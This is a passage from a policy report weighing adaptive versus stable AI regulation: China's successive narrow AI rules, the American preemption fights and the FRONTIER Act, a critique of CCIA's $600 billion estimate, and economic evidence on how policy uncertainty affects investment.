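The value of being able to revise a rule also depends on good evidence. If lawmakers had only an even chance of learning the truth in time, the ability to revise would be worth 2.1. If the evidence made severe harm look mild in one case out of five, it would be worth about 2.9, because relaxing a rule by mistake is much worse than keeping it strict for too long. And if lawmakers were already 95% sure that the harm was severe, it would be worth just 0.3. The case for adaptive rules is therefore strongest where lawmakers are unsure and can expect to learn more soon.

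### China's succession of narrow rules

China does not yet have a general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or problem as it appears.

| Subject | Year of the rule | Main concern, according to Legal 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Platforms could manipulate opinion and behaviour without accountability |
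| Synthetic media, including deepfakes | 2023 | Impersonation and false information |
| Generative AI services | 2023 | Unlawful content, misinformation and misuse of personal data |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 2025 | People could not tell it from human work |
| Ethics review | 2026 | Existing ethics guidelines lacked enforcement |
| AI companions | 2026 | Emotional dependence and manipulation |

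China's later AI rules reuse and correct parts of the earlier ones. According to Sheehan, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the first rule set up a registry where companies file information about their algorithms, and the second amended it. The synthetic-media rule required conspicuous labels, and the 2025 measures added hidden identifiers in a file's metadata and a mandatory technical standard. A 2023 draft on generative AI required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", a requirement the Carnegie Endowment (2023) said chatbots might never meet. According to Legal 500's summary, the final measures instead require lawful training data, content review and a way for users to complain.

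Companies had some influence on this process. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it as iterative and lists mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies among the participants. General laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information provide a more stable base beneath the changing rules. This resembles Schrepel's proposal to separate lasting principles from adjustable details.

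China's record shows that a government can revise AI rules quickly, but it is weaker evidence that doing so makes people safer. Information control was a central aim of the first three rules, so regulators were partly learning how to supervise speech. Companies also could not tell from the early rules when the next one would come or what would prompt it. The internet regulator released its draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025, Chambers reports, and the final measures took effect the following July. Companies in that business therefore had little more than six months from the draft's release until they had to comply.

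China now plans to add a general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, said the government would draw on its experience of AI governance and speed up work on a "basic and comprehensive" law. The agency also wants safety standards that cover the whole life cycle of AI systems. *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations* quotes Sheehan's earlier description of the narrow rules as groundwork for a "capstone" law. On that reading, the government experimented with details first and is leaving the general framework until last, whereas the EU began with the framework. Legal 500 notes that no official draft has appeared, so it is not yet clear how easily officials will be able to change the law.

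### The rule-of-law objection

People can follow a rule only if they know what it is before they act. If officials can change a rule whenever they like, it cannot guide anyone's conduct, and officials can use changes to reward friends or punish critics. Reuel and Undheim acknowledge that political thinkers have long considered stable legislation necessary for due process and legal certainty.

Supporters of adaptive rules can reply that a legislature can fix the procedure for changing a rule without permanently fixing its content. A statute can limit how far a rule can change, require officials to give notice of any change, and forbid them to apply it to anything firms did before the notice period ended. Firms would not know next year's rule, but they would know that it could not change before a certain date or beyond certain limits. Vague conditions such as "where appropriate" would undermine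 this predictability, which is one reason to prefer Schrepel's predetermined thresholds.

This reply deals with much of the worry about arbitrary power, but it may not reassure investors. A scheduled review gives every firm a date to wait for, like the one that delayed the €10 million purchase. Capping the strictness of the revised rule would make waiting less attractive. But if the harm turned out to be worse than the cap allowed for, the regulator would have to ask the legislature for a new law. Economists have built formal models of how much freedom to give an official in this position.

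Legislators who fix a procedure in advance also have to anticipate which evidence will matter, and Collingridge's dilemma applies to that choice too. If the early railway authorities had written a trigger for review into their rules, they might well have chosen reports of passengers struggling to breathe, and an exploding boiler would not have set it off. Legislators can guard against this by adding general reviews on fixed dates, or by allowing several bodies to request one. Each extra way of reopening a rule makes it more likely that someone will notice an unexpected harm, but also gives firms less reason to expect the present rule to last.

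## The case for holding off on new rules

Legislators who cannot tell which evidence will matter could also wait to write the rule until they know more. The best argument for waiting is that laws are easier to pass than to repeal. Once a rule is in force, officials administer it, consultants sell advice on it, and firms that have paid to comply may want to keep it as a burden on newer rivals. An early mistake can therefore stay in law long after people recognise it.

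In the two-period example of a light and a strict rule, if the legislature can tighten rules but never manages to relax them, a strict start is worth 6.8 and a light start 8.6, so the light rule should come first. But the strict rule should still come first if nobody can stop severe harm once it has begun. The argument therefore works best for harms that people can notice and reverse. It may also exaggerate how hard it is to relax a rule, since Colorado and the EU both loosened or postponed major AI duties before firms had to meet them.

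People still have legal protection while lawmakers wait, because laws on discrimination, consumer fraud, negligence and defective products apply whatever tools a company uses. If the Denver employer's software marks down older applicants, they can sue for age discrimination without any AI statute. But they first have to suspect the software, which is hard if nobody tells them that it scored them. The threat of lawsuits also gives a developer too little reason to guard against a disaster whose damage it could never pay for.

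Supporters of restraint also argue that one light national standard would be more predictable than many state laws. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* urged Congress to stop state AI mandates from reaching beyond state borders and undermining a national market. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for a national law that would temporarily displace state laws (preemption) and provide "a single, predictable standard" while Congress develops a lasting framework. In the United States, holding off requires a new statute, because the states will keep legislating if Congress does nothing.

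### The American attempts at preemption

The first major attempt offered almost no regulation in exchange. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, it would have replaced every state law aimed specifically at AI "with essentially nothing". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to drop it once it was clearly going to fail.

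By November, House Republican leaders were considering whether to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", but this attempt failed too. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order created the Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

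On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan text on 4 June, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on the use of AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

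Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Safety groups disliked the draft compromise. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the existing minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

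Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Their duties would include annual independent audits, public reports on new models and reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill would displace the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois but spare laws on businesses that use AI. Colorado's rules on hiring tools would therefore presumably survive.

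Rep. Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that under the July text, state laws would lose force immediately, while the private market for assessing developers' safety work would take years to set up. The preemption in that text also had no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties, the ban on state laws would remain. Developers would then have the light regulation that the moratorium had promised, even though no legislature would have chosen it.

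On 19 November 2026, Trahan's office published a summary of a revised bill that changes this clause to floor preemption, which lets more protective state laws stand. The full text has not appeared. A developer that in August expected a single national rulebook now has to allow for a national minimum with stricter state laws above it.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a different bargain. Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some models. Developers could appeal in federal court, and the bill would override state laws. No text was available in September, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement as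 elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

Bills that have not passed will lapse in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats controlling both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) judged on 7 December, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, that the elections would not end the variety of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Industry groups began by asking Congress to prevent regulation, but any national standard they get now will probably impose substantial duties.

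### What the $600 billion estimate assumes

Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws can cite an estimate that it would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate is by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, in the group's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). About $39 billion would come from cheaper government contracts, and $561 billion from taxes on the extra output that AI makes possible.

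The tax figure starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. Wagener applies this percentage to the $43.9 trillion economy that the Congressional Budget Office expects in that year, which gives about $659 billion of extra output. Wagener assumes that the gain grows in equal yearly steps from 2026 and that the government collects 17.3% of it in tax.

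But Arnon compared an economy with AI to one without it, not one set of laws to another. The forecast combines the share of work that AI could do, the share worth automating, the savings in labour costs and how fast earlier technologies such as cloud computing spread. Arnon published it in September 2025, when no federal law preempted state AI rules, and it does not depend on Congress passing one. By crediting the whole 1.5% to preemption, Wagener in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy before 2036 if state laws stayed in place. The article itself makes the weaker claim that adoption would "likely slow significantly".

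A more reasonable calculation would start from the length of the delay. The table keeps Wagener's other figures and changes only this assumption.

| Effect of state laws on the economic gain from AI | Extra federal revenue from preemption, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| They prevent all of it through 2035, as CCIA's figures imply | $561 billion |
| They delay all of it by two years | About $186 billion |
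| They delay all of it by one year | About $97 billion |
| They permanently remove a tenth of it | About $56 billion |
| They have no effect | $0 |

State laws would have to hold up AI across the whole economy to cause even a one-year delay. The studies behind Arnon's estimate of cost savings mostly concern programming, customer service, writing and consulting, and a law on hiring decisions would barely affect most of that work. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but does not sort them by how much they burden businesses. Firms still have trouble predicting state law, because only about one bill in nine passed and they could not have known in January which ones would.

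Arnon's own preliminary estimate was that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. The two measures differ because growth can affect spending as well as revenue, but it is odd for preemption to bring in more than AI itself. The assumption that extra output is taxed at the historical average rate may also be too generous. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale found an AI boom would do little for the federal budget under current tax policy.

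For the smaller part of the estimate, Wagener assumes that uniform rules would increase AI use among government contractors by 20%, but gives no evidence for this figure. Wagener multiplies it by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI, then applies the resulting 3% to $1.3 trillion of contracts to get a saving of $39 billion. The multiplication is correct if 20 more workers in every hundred start using AI. If half of workers already use it and their number grows by 20%, the saving is about $20 billion.

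Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener estimated the benefit at up to $269 billion. Contract savings were higher in that version, at $65 billion, because it assumed a 25% productivity gain. Tax revenue was much lower, at $204 billion, because it added a constant $120 billion to output each year, whereas the later version let the gain grow. Neither version measures how much state laws slow adoption, so the increase from $269 billion to $600 billion gives Congress no new information about those laws.

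CCIA's reasons for expecting some delay are still plausible. Vendors may spend time on state-specific features, and insurers may refuse to cover a tool that exposes its users to lawsuits in a large state. These problems could be serious for a small company. A full assessment would also subtract the harm that state laws prevent, which the estimate leaves out.

### Restraint in Britain and Japan

Britain and Japan have held off on new rules without having to override regional AI laws. Britain's government told existing regulators in 2023 to apply general principles to AI within their own fields. Labour then won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

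In October 2025, the British government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", a regulatory sandbox in which officials would temporarily switch off or adjust particular existing requirements for licensed trials in areas such as health care and transport. A firm would know its terms for the trial in detail, but it could not be sure that they would still apply afterwards, when it would have to decide whether to invest on a large scale. Meanwhile, the government had promised a law for developers of powerful models but had not published a text or set a date, which may make Britain less attractive for long projects.

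Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the law came fully into force that September. It set up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the act contains no fines for those that don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and respond with guidance and advice.

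Japanese firms therefore know more than British developers about who makes AI policy and how officials will probably respond to a problem. They know less about what that response will require, because officials can issue new guidance without a new statute. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat that guidance as an order. Japan's light law provides predictability mainly through the institutions it created and the way officials usually use them.

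### Whether having no rules gives certainty

Where there is no AI statute, firms still have to predict what courts will decide. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant first sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in February 2023. Vendors and employers did not have even a preliminary ruling on whether the vendor could be responsible until July 2024, when a federal court in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025 the court allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged forty or over. A statute could have divided responsibility between vendors and employers in advance.

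Preemption of AI-specific laws would not remove this uncertainty. CCIA itself warns that the risk of lawsuits in one state can freeze a whole category of AI tools. But both the FRONTIER Act and the moratorium would leave general law in place, so firms would still face negligence or discrimination claims. Enforcement of general law can also change without a vote in Congress. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves, and a later president can reverse the order.

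Disputes over whether state laws are valid make planning harder still. If the Justice Department persuades a court to suspend a law shortly before it takes effect, and an appeals court then restores it, a firm that stopped preparing would not be ready to comply. It is also unclear how far the Constitution limits state AI laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California restrict the sale of pork from other states based on how farmers had kept the pigs, and refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. Preemption would end some of these disputes, but courts would then have to decide new ones, such as whether a state's rule on medical chatbots regulates the use of a model or its development.

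Expectations about future laws may matter most to a firm making a long investment. A legislature that holds off on new rules cannot bind its successors to do the same, and it will find restraint hardest to maintain after a serious accident, when firms have already spent their money and the public wants action. A promise to hold off is therefore as open to time inconsistency as any other promise about future policy.

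Supporters of restraint can reply that all these uncertainties do less harm than a bad statute. A firm would always choose the risk of a bad law over the certainty of one. In the example of the €10 million tool, the opportunity to buy is worth nothing if a strict rule is certain, but €2.7 million if there is no rule yet and an even chance of a strict one next year. If the chance of a strict rule is only 10%, the firm buys at once and expects to make €5 million.

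If a lasting, moderate law reduced the tool's return from €16 million to €13 million, the firm would buy now and make €3 million, slightly more than the €2.7 million it can expect with no rule now and even odds of a strict one later. If the chance of a strict rule were only 10%, the moderate law would have to leave a return of more than €15 million to be the better choice. Whether restraint helps investors therefore depends on how likely a strict law is later and how demanding a statute would be now. Developers of the largest models in the United States already have little chance of avoiding AI-specific duties, since three states have passed laws for them and the leading federal proposals since June 2026 would all impose duties.

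A modest statute would not rule out a harsher one after an accident, so supporters of early legislation cannot promise complete certainty either. Their better argument is that legislators gain from waiting only if they learn something in the meantime. Developers hold much of the evidence about what the most capable models do and how they fail. Unless developers have a duty to report incidents or admit auditors, a legislature that waits two years may learn little.

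## Does uncertainty hold back investment? Evidence from other industries

These comparisons between a law now and a possible law later depend on firms responding to uncertainty as the theory of waiting predicts. AI laws are too new for a good test of this, but energy companies, manufacturers and makers of medical devices have dealt with changing policy for decades. Vinals Musquera and Brennen base their claim that uncertainty disrupts innovation more than regulation does partly on studies of such industries.

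Their claim is hard to test because events that make policy less predictable usually also lead firms to expect stricter or lighter rules. Suppose the buyer of the €10 million tool had been certain of a light rule and now sees even odds of a strict one. The tool's average return falls from €16 million to €11 million and also becomes uncertain. A researcher who saw only the postponed purchase could not tell which change caused it. Recessions cause a similar problem because governments tend to rethink their policies when the economy is weak, and firms cut investment then anyway.

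### Measuring uncertainty with newspapers

Nobody can observe policy uncertainty directly, so economists often estimate it from the news. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched ten leading American newspapers from 1985 onwards. They counted the articles that contained "uncertain" or "uncertainty", "economic" or "economy", and at least one policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House". They divided each newspaper's monthly count by the number of articles it published that month, scaled the ten series to vary by the same amount, and averaged them. The index has a mean of 100 for 1985 to 2009.

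A keyword search can pick up irrelevant articles, so Baker and colleagues had students read 12,000 articles and judge whether each one discussed policy uncertainty. An index built from the students' judgments closely followed the computer's, with a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers produced similar results. Not every political fight raises the index. The partial federal government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 generated more than 8,000 articles, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty.

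Baker and colleagues estimate that an unexpected rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–2006 and 2011–2012 is followed by a fall of about 6% in investment and 0.35% in employment. They also found that when the index rose, firms that sold more to the government cut investment and hiring by more than other firms did, even after allowing for general nervousness among stock market investors. They accept that neither result proves that uncertainty caused the cuts.

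Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found that individual firms invested less when a news-based index of policy uncertainty was higher. The relationship was significantly stronger at firms whose investments were harder to reverse. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found the same pattern in takeovers, with the largest effect on deals that are difficult to undo. The theory of waiting predicts this pattern, but a weak economy could also cause it, because a recession might do more damage to firms with specialised equipment that they cannot sell.

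### When the weak economy comes first

In *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, Akey, Julio and Liu (2023) tested that possibility with twelve text-based indices, including the one by Baker and colleagues. They tried to predict each index from earlier figures for wages, prices, employment, industrial production, consumer sentiment and GDP. These figures explained more than half of the variation over time in most of the indices. Newspapers apparently write more about policy and uncertainty after the economy weakens.

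Akey and colleagues then split each index into the part that the economy predicted and a remainder. The remainder still jumped at presidential elections, the September 2001 attacks and the dispute over the federal debt ceiling. Firms invested less when the predicted part was high, but in most tests the remainder had no effect on investment, and occasionally investment rose with it. Takeovers also followed only the predicted part, which casts doubt on the finding by Bonaime and colleagues.

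This is a serious objection to the evidence from general indices, though it does not show that uncertainty is harmless. A recession may reduce investment partly by making policy unpredictable, and this method would attribute that effect to the economy. The events behind the remaining uncertainty may also be the wrong ones to study. A dispute over the debt ceiling, for example, usually ends within months and has little to do with the rules that a particular factory or product must meet.

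One way around the objection is to use an instrument, something that changes uncertainty for reasons unrelated to the economy. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, built one for American climate policy. They identified 146 events that considerably changed how predictable the policy was and had mainly political, ideological or climate-related causes. Examples include decisions to join or leave the Paris Agreement and the failure of bills to cap emissions. They measured the unexpected part of the press coverage of each event. Because some events pointed towards stricter policy and others towards looser policy, they could also remove the part of the coverage that reflected a change in strictness.

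Gavriilidis and colleagues estimate that a 50% increase in climate policy uncertainty, about the size of the rise over the 2016–2020 election cycle, reduces private investment by nearly 2% and output by 0.5%. Listed firms also cut research spending by 1.6%. Consumer prices rose while output fell, which is some evidence that a weak economy did not cause the result, because an ordinary drop in demand would have pushed prices down.

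The estimate still depends on which events the researchers chose and how well they could measure strictness from newspaper articles. It is also an average across industries that responded differently. Mining, oil and gas companies and utilities invested more at first. Gavriilidis and colleagues think they may have hurried to start fossil-fuel projects before stricter rules arrived. Some expect a similar "race to market" before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.

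### Varying price and uncertainty separately

An experiment can separate uncertainty from strictness more cleanly than any historical record. In February 2026, Dolls, Link and colleagues asked 830 German manufacturers to consider five hypothetical projects for cutting emissions (*When Do Firms Invest Green?*, 2026). Each project came with an expected carbon price, between €50 and €200 a tonne, and a range around it, from zero to plus or minus 100%. A computer drew the two numbers independently, so a wide range was as likely to accompany a low price as a high one. The carbon price represents strictness, because a higher price gives firms more reason to invest in avoiding emissions.

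Firms rated how likely they were to go ahead on an eleven-point scale. Raising the carbon price from €50 to €200 increased the average rating by 1.38 points, and widening the range of price uncertainty from zero to plus or minus 100% reduced it by almost as much, 1.27 points. Dolls and colleagues calculate that each percentage point of uncertainty discouraged firms as much as a price cut of €1.40. They put uncertainty in the EU carbon market in 2024 and 2025 at around plus or minus 30%. By their estimate, that would discourage firms as much as cutting about €42 from a price that has recently been between €70 and €90.

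This is the best evidence that uncertainty matters separately from stringency, because widening the range of possible prices did not change the expected price. However, the firms were not spending real money, and only 36% of those invited gave usable answers. The survey also did not tell firms that they would learn the price if they waited, so they may have marked down the uncertain projects because they disliked the risk of a loss rather than because they saw value in waiting. If so, to remove the problem a government would have to narrow the range of possible outcomes, for instance with a minimum carbon price, and not just announce its decision sooner.

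On a scale where zero is neutral, firms that considered climate policy credible gave an average rating of 1.44, compared with 0.09 for firms that did not. Dolls and colleagues did not assign these opinions at random, so firms that trust climate policy may be keener on green projects for other reasons. Firms that saw a high risk of policy reversal also responded only about half as strongly to a higher price. Making a rule stricter may therefore achieve less than a government expects if firms doubt the rule will last.

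A German court ruling provides less clear evidence about real investment plans. On 15 November 2023 the Constitutional Court removed €60 billion from the government's €103 billion climate fund. Steffen (2026), in *Investing in Transformation*, used a language model to classify what executives said about investment in calls with shareholders and analysts. The green share of planned investment fell from 16% to 10.4% and had not recovered by the third quarter of 2025. Steffen calls this a shock to credibility, because firms could still borrow and sell shares as before. But many firms had presumably hoped for some of the €60 billion, and losing a subsidy makes a project less profitable even if the firm still trusts the government. The study also had no unaffected firms for comparison.

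### Waiting for a particular rule

Studies of a single rule measure something closer to what an AI company faces. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examined American state laws that require electricity suppliers to get part of their power from renewable sources. Investment in renewable power rose after states passed these laws, but significantly less in states that had previously reversed a regulatory reform. Investors seem to have trusted the new laws less in those states. But a past reversal is only a proxy for investors' beliefs, and states with such a history may have been less attractive for other reasons.

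Holburn (2012) similarly argues that greater regulatory risk was one reason renewable energy investment lagged in Ontario but not in Texas. Texas passed a renewable energy requirement in 1999 that led to a target of 5,880 megawatts of capacity by 2015, and investment had far exceeded that target by 2010. Ontario set a goal in 2003 of 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and reached barely half of it. A comparison of two places cannot show how much regulatory risk contributed to the difference.

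Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, studied a case in which some firms were less sure than others that a rule would apply to them. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that, from 2010, coal-fired power plants in eastern states would need two permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas argued in court that the agency should not have included them. Until the court decided in December 2008, plants in those states did not know whether they would have to comply.

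A plant could prepare by installing a scrubber, an expensive device that removes sulphur from exhaust gases. By 2009, coal units in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have installed one than units in other states under the rule. According to the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), plants with a lower chance of regulation cut their pollution by 13% less on average, and uncertainty added $124 million to compliance costs by delaying worthwhile investments. Dorsey's earlier estimate of the cost was twice as high, so the figure is not very reliable.

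The court eventually ruled that Texas and Florida had to comply, and plants there then became more likely than others to install scrubbers. Minnesota won its case, and Dorsey estimated in the earlier version that plants there had saved $81 million by waiting. The effect on emissions was also about a third as large at plants under a type of regulation that can let them recover the cost of new equipment from their customers, which fits the theory of waiting.

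Besides creating uncertainty, the lawsuit made regulation less likely, which reduces the value of a scrubber even to a firm that cannot wait. Suppose a scrubber costs $100 million and saves $130 million if the rule applies, but only $50 million if it does not. At even odds the average saving is $90 million, so the firm would refuse to buy even if it had to decide that day. Dorsey's results combine this effect with the value of waiting. Dorsey points out that policy uncertainty is usually a change in the probability that a fixed policy will go ahead. A regulator whose rule is challenged in court can expect both effects.

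*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) examined uncertainty in the US approval process for medical devices. The first device of a new kind spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the process than later devices of the same kind. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes Stern's example of a defibrillator, which was delayed by a lack of guidelines rather than by unfamiliar technology.

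Publishing guidance seems to help. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that approvals were about 40% (6.1 months) faster after the regulator issued guidance, based on Stern's study of nine devices. The sample is small, and officials may have written the guidance once they understood the devices better, in which case approvals might have sped up anyway. Still, the size of the change suggests that a regulator can remove much of this kind of uncertainty without relaxing its safety requirements.

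Vinals Musquera and Brennen fairly cite Stern's study as evidence that ambiguity slows innovation, but the study measures how long approval took, not whether firms invested less. Stern also cautioned, in a discussion on IGERT Video Hall, that the results apply only to devices that the regulator eventually approved and that were not later withdrawn for safety reasons. The results therefore cannot show how many devices companies abandoned, or how many dangerous ones a slow review kept away from patients.

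*Uncertainty and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, by Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, provides broader but less precise evidence on innovation itself. Across 81 economies between 1976 and 2020, increases in uncertainty led to a lasting fall in green energy patents. The fall was larger in countries with less strict environmental rules, perhaps because strict rules assure inventors of some demand for clean technology even when other conditions are unclear. But the study combines economic and policy uncertainty, so, as with the newspaper indices, it is hard to separate the effects of policy from those of the state of the economy.

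### Firms that invested anyway

*Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) found that German electricity companies did not necessarily postpone investments in the early years of the EU carbon market, even though they did not know how the rules would develop and power stations last for decades. The study covered companies that made up 80% of the country's power generation.

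Companies had three motives for investing despite the uncertainty. Some wanted to secure resources that would give them an advantage over competitors. A company that waits for clear rules might find that a rival has taken the best site. Others could combine the new investment with assets they already had, which made it more valuable. Companies also invested to relieve outside pressure. The publisher's summary, *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), explains that electricity companies made some of their investments because society expected them to act on carbon emissions.

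All three motives are compatible with the theory of waiting, because each either makes delay more expensive or gives the firm a benefit that does not depend on the future rule. Hoffmann and colleagues disprove only the simpler claim that uncertain firms always wait. Their case study cannot show how much the same companies would have invested under settled rules, so uncertainty may still have reduced their total investment.

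Investing early can also hurt a company. When German politicians questioned the EU carbon market in early 2026, shares in the steelmaker Salzgitter and the cement company Heidelberg Materials fell sharply, according to the Wuppertal Institute's *EU ETS The Price of Uncertainty*. Both had already invested billions in cleaner production, which pays off only if emitting carbon stays expensive. Investors were probably reacting to the prospect of a weaker policy as much as to uncertainty about it. The falls give other companies a reason to invest more slowly, even if politicians leave the carbon market unchanged.

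### What carries over to AI

The strongest pattern across these studies is that uncertainty matters more when a firm cannot undo its investment, so it should reduce most purchases of AI software only slightly. An employer that pays monthly for a scoring tool can cancel if Colorado's rules turn out badly. A three-year licence and the work of connecting the tool to personnel records are riskier, but both cost little compared with a scrubber. AI tools also go out of date quickly, so a year's delay uses up a larger share of a tool's useful life than of a power plant's.

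An investment in a data centre is much harder to reverse, since the owner cannot move the building or the grid connection. But a data centre can serve thousands of different uses, so if a rule makes hiring software unprofitable, the owner can rent the same chips to someone else. Uncertainty about electricity supply or planning permission could easily matter more than uncertainty about that kind of rule. A law that might ban or limit very large training runs would be a more serious concern, because it would threaten the main purpose of some of the most expensive sites.

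Certified medical AI is cheap to copy, but its makers face large sunk costs for clinical evidence and official assessment, and they depend heavily on a single set of rules. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's work to medical software and distinguishes uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application should contain. A regulator can reduce uncertainty about applications by publishing guidance, but uncertainty about how a product works may last until doctors have used it for some time.

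Even in this field, the European evidence is thin. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the claim that delays under the EU's device rules reduce innovation rested largely on manufacturers' own reports. It describes a new economic model in which slow assessment discourages development by using up part of a product's patent life. Companies would lose that time even if they knew exactly how long assessment would take, so faster assessment would help more than greater certainty.

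For AI safety, the power plants may be the most useful comparison, because a scrubber is an investment in compliance. AI companies that doubt whether a duty will last may likewise prefer measures they can easily drop. For example, an employer might ask recruiters to double-check rejections for a few months instead of paying to rebuild a biased tool. Coal plants run for decades, so those in Texas and Florida could still install scrubbers after waiting three and a half years for the court to rule. Many AI products will not be in use that long, and a company that waits for a similar ruling may replace its product before adding the safeguard.

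## What is known about AI adoption and investment across jurisdictions

Researchers have also begun to study AI companies, their customers and their investors directly. Businesses most often quote figures from surveys that ask firms why they are delaying. Experiments and studies of actual investment provide better evidence, but nearly all of them measure the effect of regulation as a whole rather than the effect of uncertainty about it.

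### What firms say about their delays

According to *Dentons report*, 69% of the business leaders surveyed by the law firm Dentons were delaying important AI investment decisions because they expected more regulation. The survey, published in November 2024, covered 450 people in Britain, Ireland and the Middle East, including chief executives and company lawyers. Dentons sells legal advice, and it released the results with recommendations on how companies could proceed.

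The 69% who blamed regulation for a delay could include companies that were sure a strict law was coming as well as companies that had no idea what to expect, so the figure doesn't measure uncertainty alone. And 63% of respondents had no formal plan for AI, so at least 32% both blamed regulation and lacked a plan. Some of them may have had no investment to postpone. Most respondents expected to spend much more on AI in three years' time, and Dentons' regional chief executive inferred from this that firms were pausing for years. But a firm that was steadily increasing its spending would have made the same forecast.

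Jones (2025), in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes a survey by the App Association, a trade group for small technology companies. Nearly 60% of the European companies surveyed blamed regulation for delays in product development, compared with 44% of the American ones. The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, so the gap of about 16 percentage points is a better guide to the effect of European rules than the 60%. The Act's high-risk duties were not yet in force, so they cannot be the main cause of the gap. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features, largely because of requirements on data handling and safety checks. The survey lists this as a drawback of regulation, though some of those features may have been unsafe. The group's president used the results to call for a pause in European regulation.

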